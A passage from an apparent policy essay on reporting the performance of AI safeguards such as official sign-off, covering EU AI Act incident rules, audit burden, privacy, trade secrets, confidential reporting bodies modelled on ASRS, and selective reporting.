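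None of these duties would produce the completed report for constructed site D. From December 2027, some of the site's wrongful decisions might count as serious incidents if they breached laws that protect fundamental rights. Even then, the authorities would receive reports on individual failures, without the 576 rejections or the neighbouring district's figures.

### Burden, secrecy and selective reporting

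Filling in fourteen fields is a lot of work for a small office. Computers can fill in several of them, including the software version, the number of recommendations and the number of rejections, and CSET has recommended exploring automated collection for incident reports. Finding out which decisions were wrong takes the most time. If an auditor needs 20 minutes per claim, the 1,800 claims in the constructed example take 600 hours, nearly a third of the time that officials spent on sign-off. Auditing 100 rejections takes about 33 hours. An office could do the small audit every quarter and the large one only when it introduces the safeguard or changes it substantially.

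Reporting in stages also spreads the work. Before launch, the office would describe the safeguard, its intended mechanism, the comparison and the outcome it plans to measure. It would add counts each quarter and appeal results as they arrive. Article 73 already lets a provider send an incomplete first incident report, and Sidhu and colleagues propose a shared identification number to link initial, follow-up and final reports.

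Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing logs than to publishing totals. A reader can learn that officials rejected 576 recommendations without seeing anyone's benefit claim. Totals for very small groups may still identify people, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover identities from anonymised data. Investigators will occasionally need the full records, so Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep them and share them on request.

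Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Short retention protects users, but it also means that after a month the archive contains mainly what the safeguards caught and very little of what they missed. A developer could reduce this bias by having reviewers check a small random sample of ordinary traffic before it is deleted, and then keeping only counts of what they found.

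Companies may also object that a detailed report would reveal trade secrets or help attackers. This is a reasonable concern for some entries, such as a filter's exact threshold or the wording that gets past it, but much less so for the number of requests the filter examined. A company could publish the totals, give the sensitive settings to a confidential body, and keep the raw logs for investigators. AI developers already accept limited sharing of this kind. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, although it is unclear how they use the agreement.

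Confidentiality makes a report harder for outsiders to check. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge this problem for incident investigations and suggest releasing part of the data or reporting regularly on trends. For safeguards, the confidential body could also confirm that the published totals match the logs.

Aviation has long had such a body, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes confidential reports of near misses and safety violations from US pilots and other aviation workers. *AI incident reporting*, a regulatory review on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that people who report typically receive limited immunity from punishment. It also repeats the claim that ASRS drastically reduced deaths in US aviation, which is hard to establish without a comparison because aircraft and training were improving too. Immunity is still a sensible incentive, since an official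 who nearly approved a disastrous recommendation has little reason to tell a manager who might punish the mistake.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary AI incident hub modelled partly on ASRS. The hub could collect near misses that no log contains, such as when a colleague notices an error in a recommendation that an official is about to approve. Like ASRS, it could not supply failure rates, because those require totals from the organisations that run the safeguards.

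Fear of legal liability may also discourage reporting. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The same assurance would make sense for routine reports, though it wouldn't stop a journalist or competitor from quoting an unflattering figure.

Selective reporting is the hardest of these problems to solve, because voluntary reports will tend to come from organisations with good results. It would help if organisations registered each deployment before launch and reported on fixed dates, whether or not any harm had occurred. If 40 agencies registered their use of sign-off and only 25 later published results, a reader could ask the other 15 why. Each report should also state how many decisions the auditors checked, so readers can allow for how hard each agency looked for errors.

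The EU could encourage such reports. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they go on sale, and the Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. That template could include fields for the denominator, the comparison and the independent audit. Because it will be voluntary, buyers may have more influence than regulators at first. A benefits agency could refuse to buy software unless the supplier agrees to provide quarterly counts, and could publish those counts alongside its record of what the officials did.
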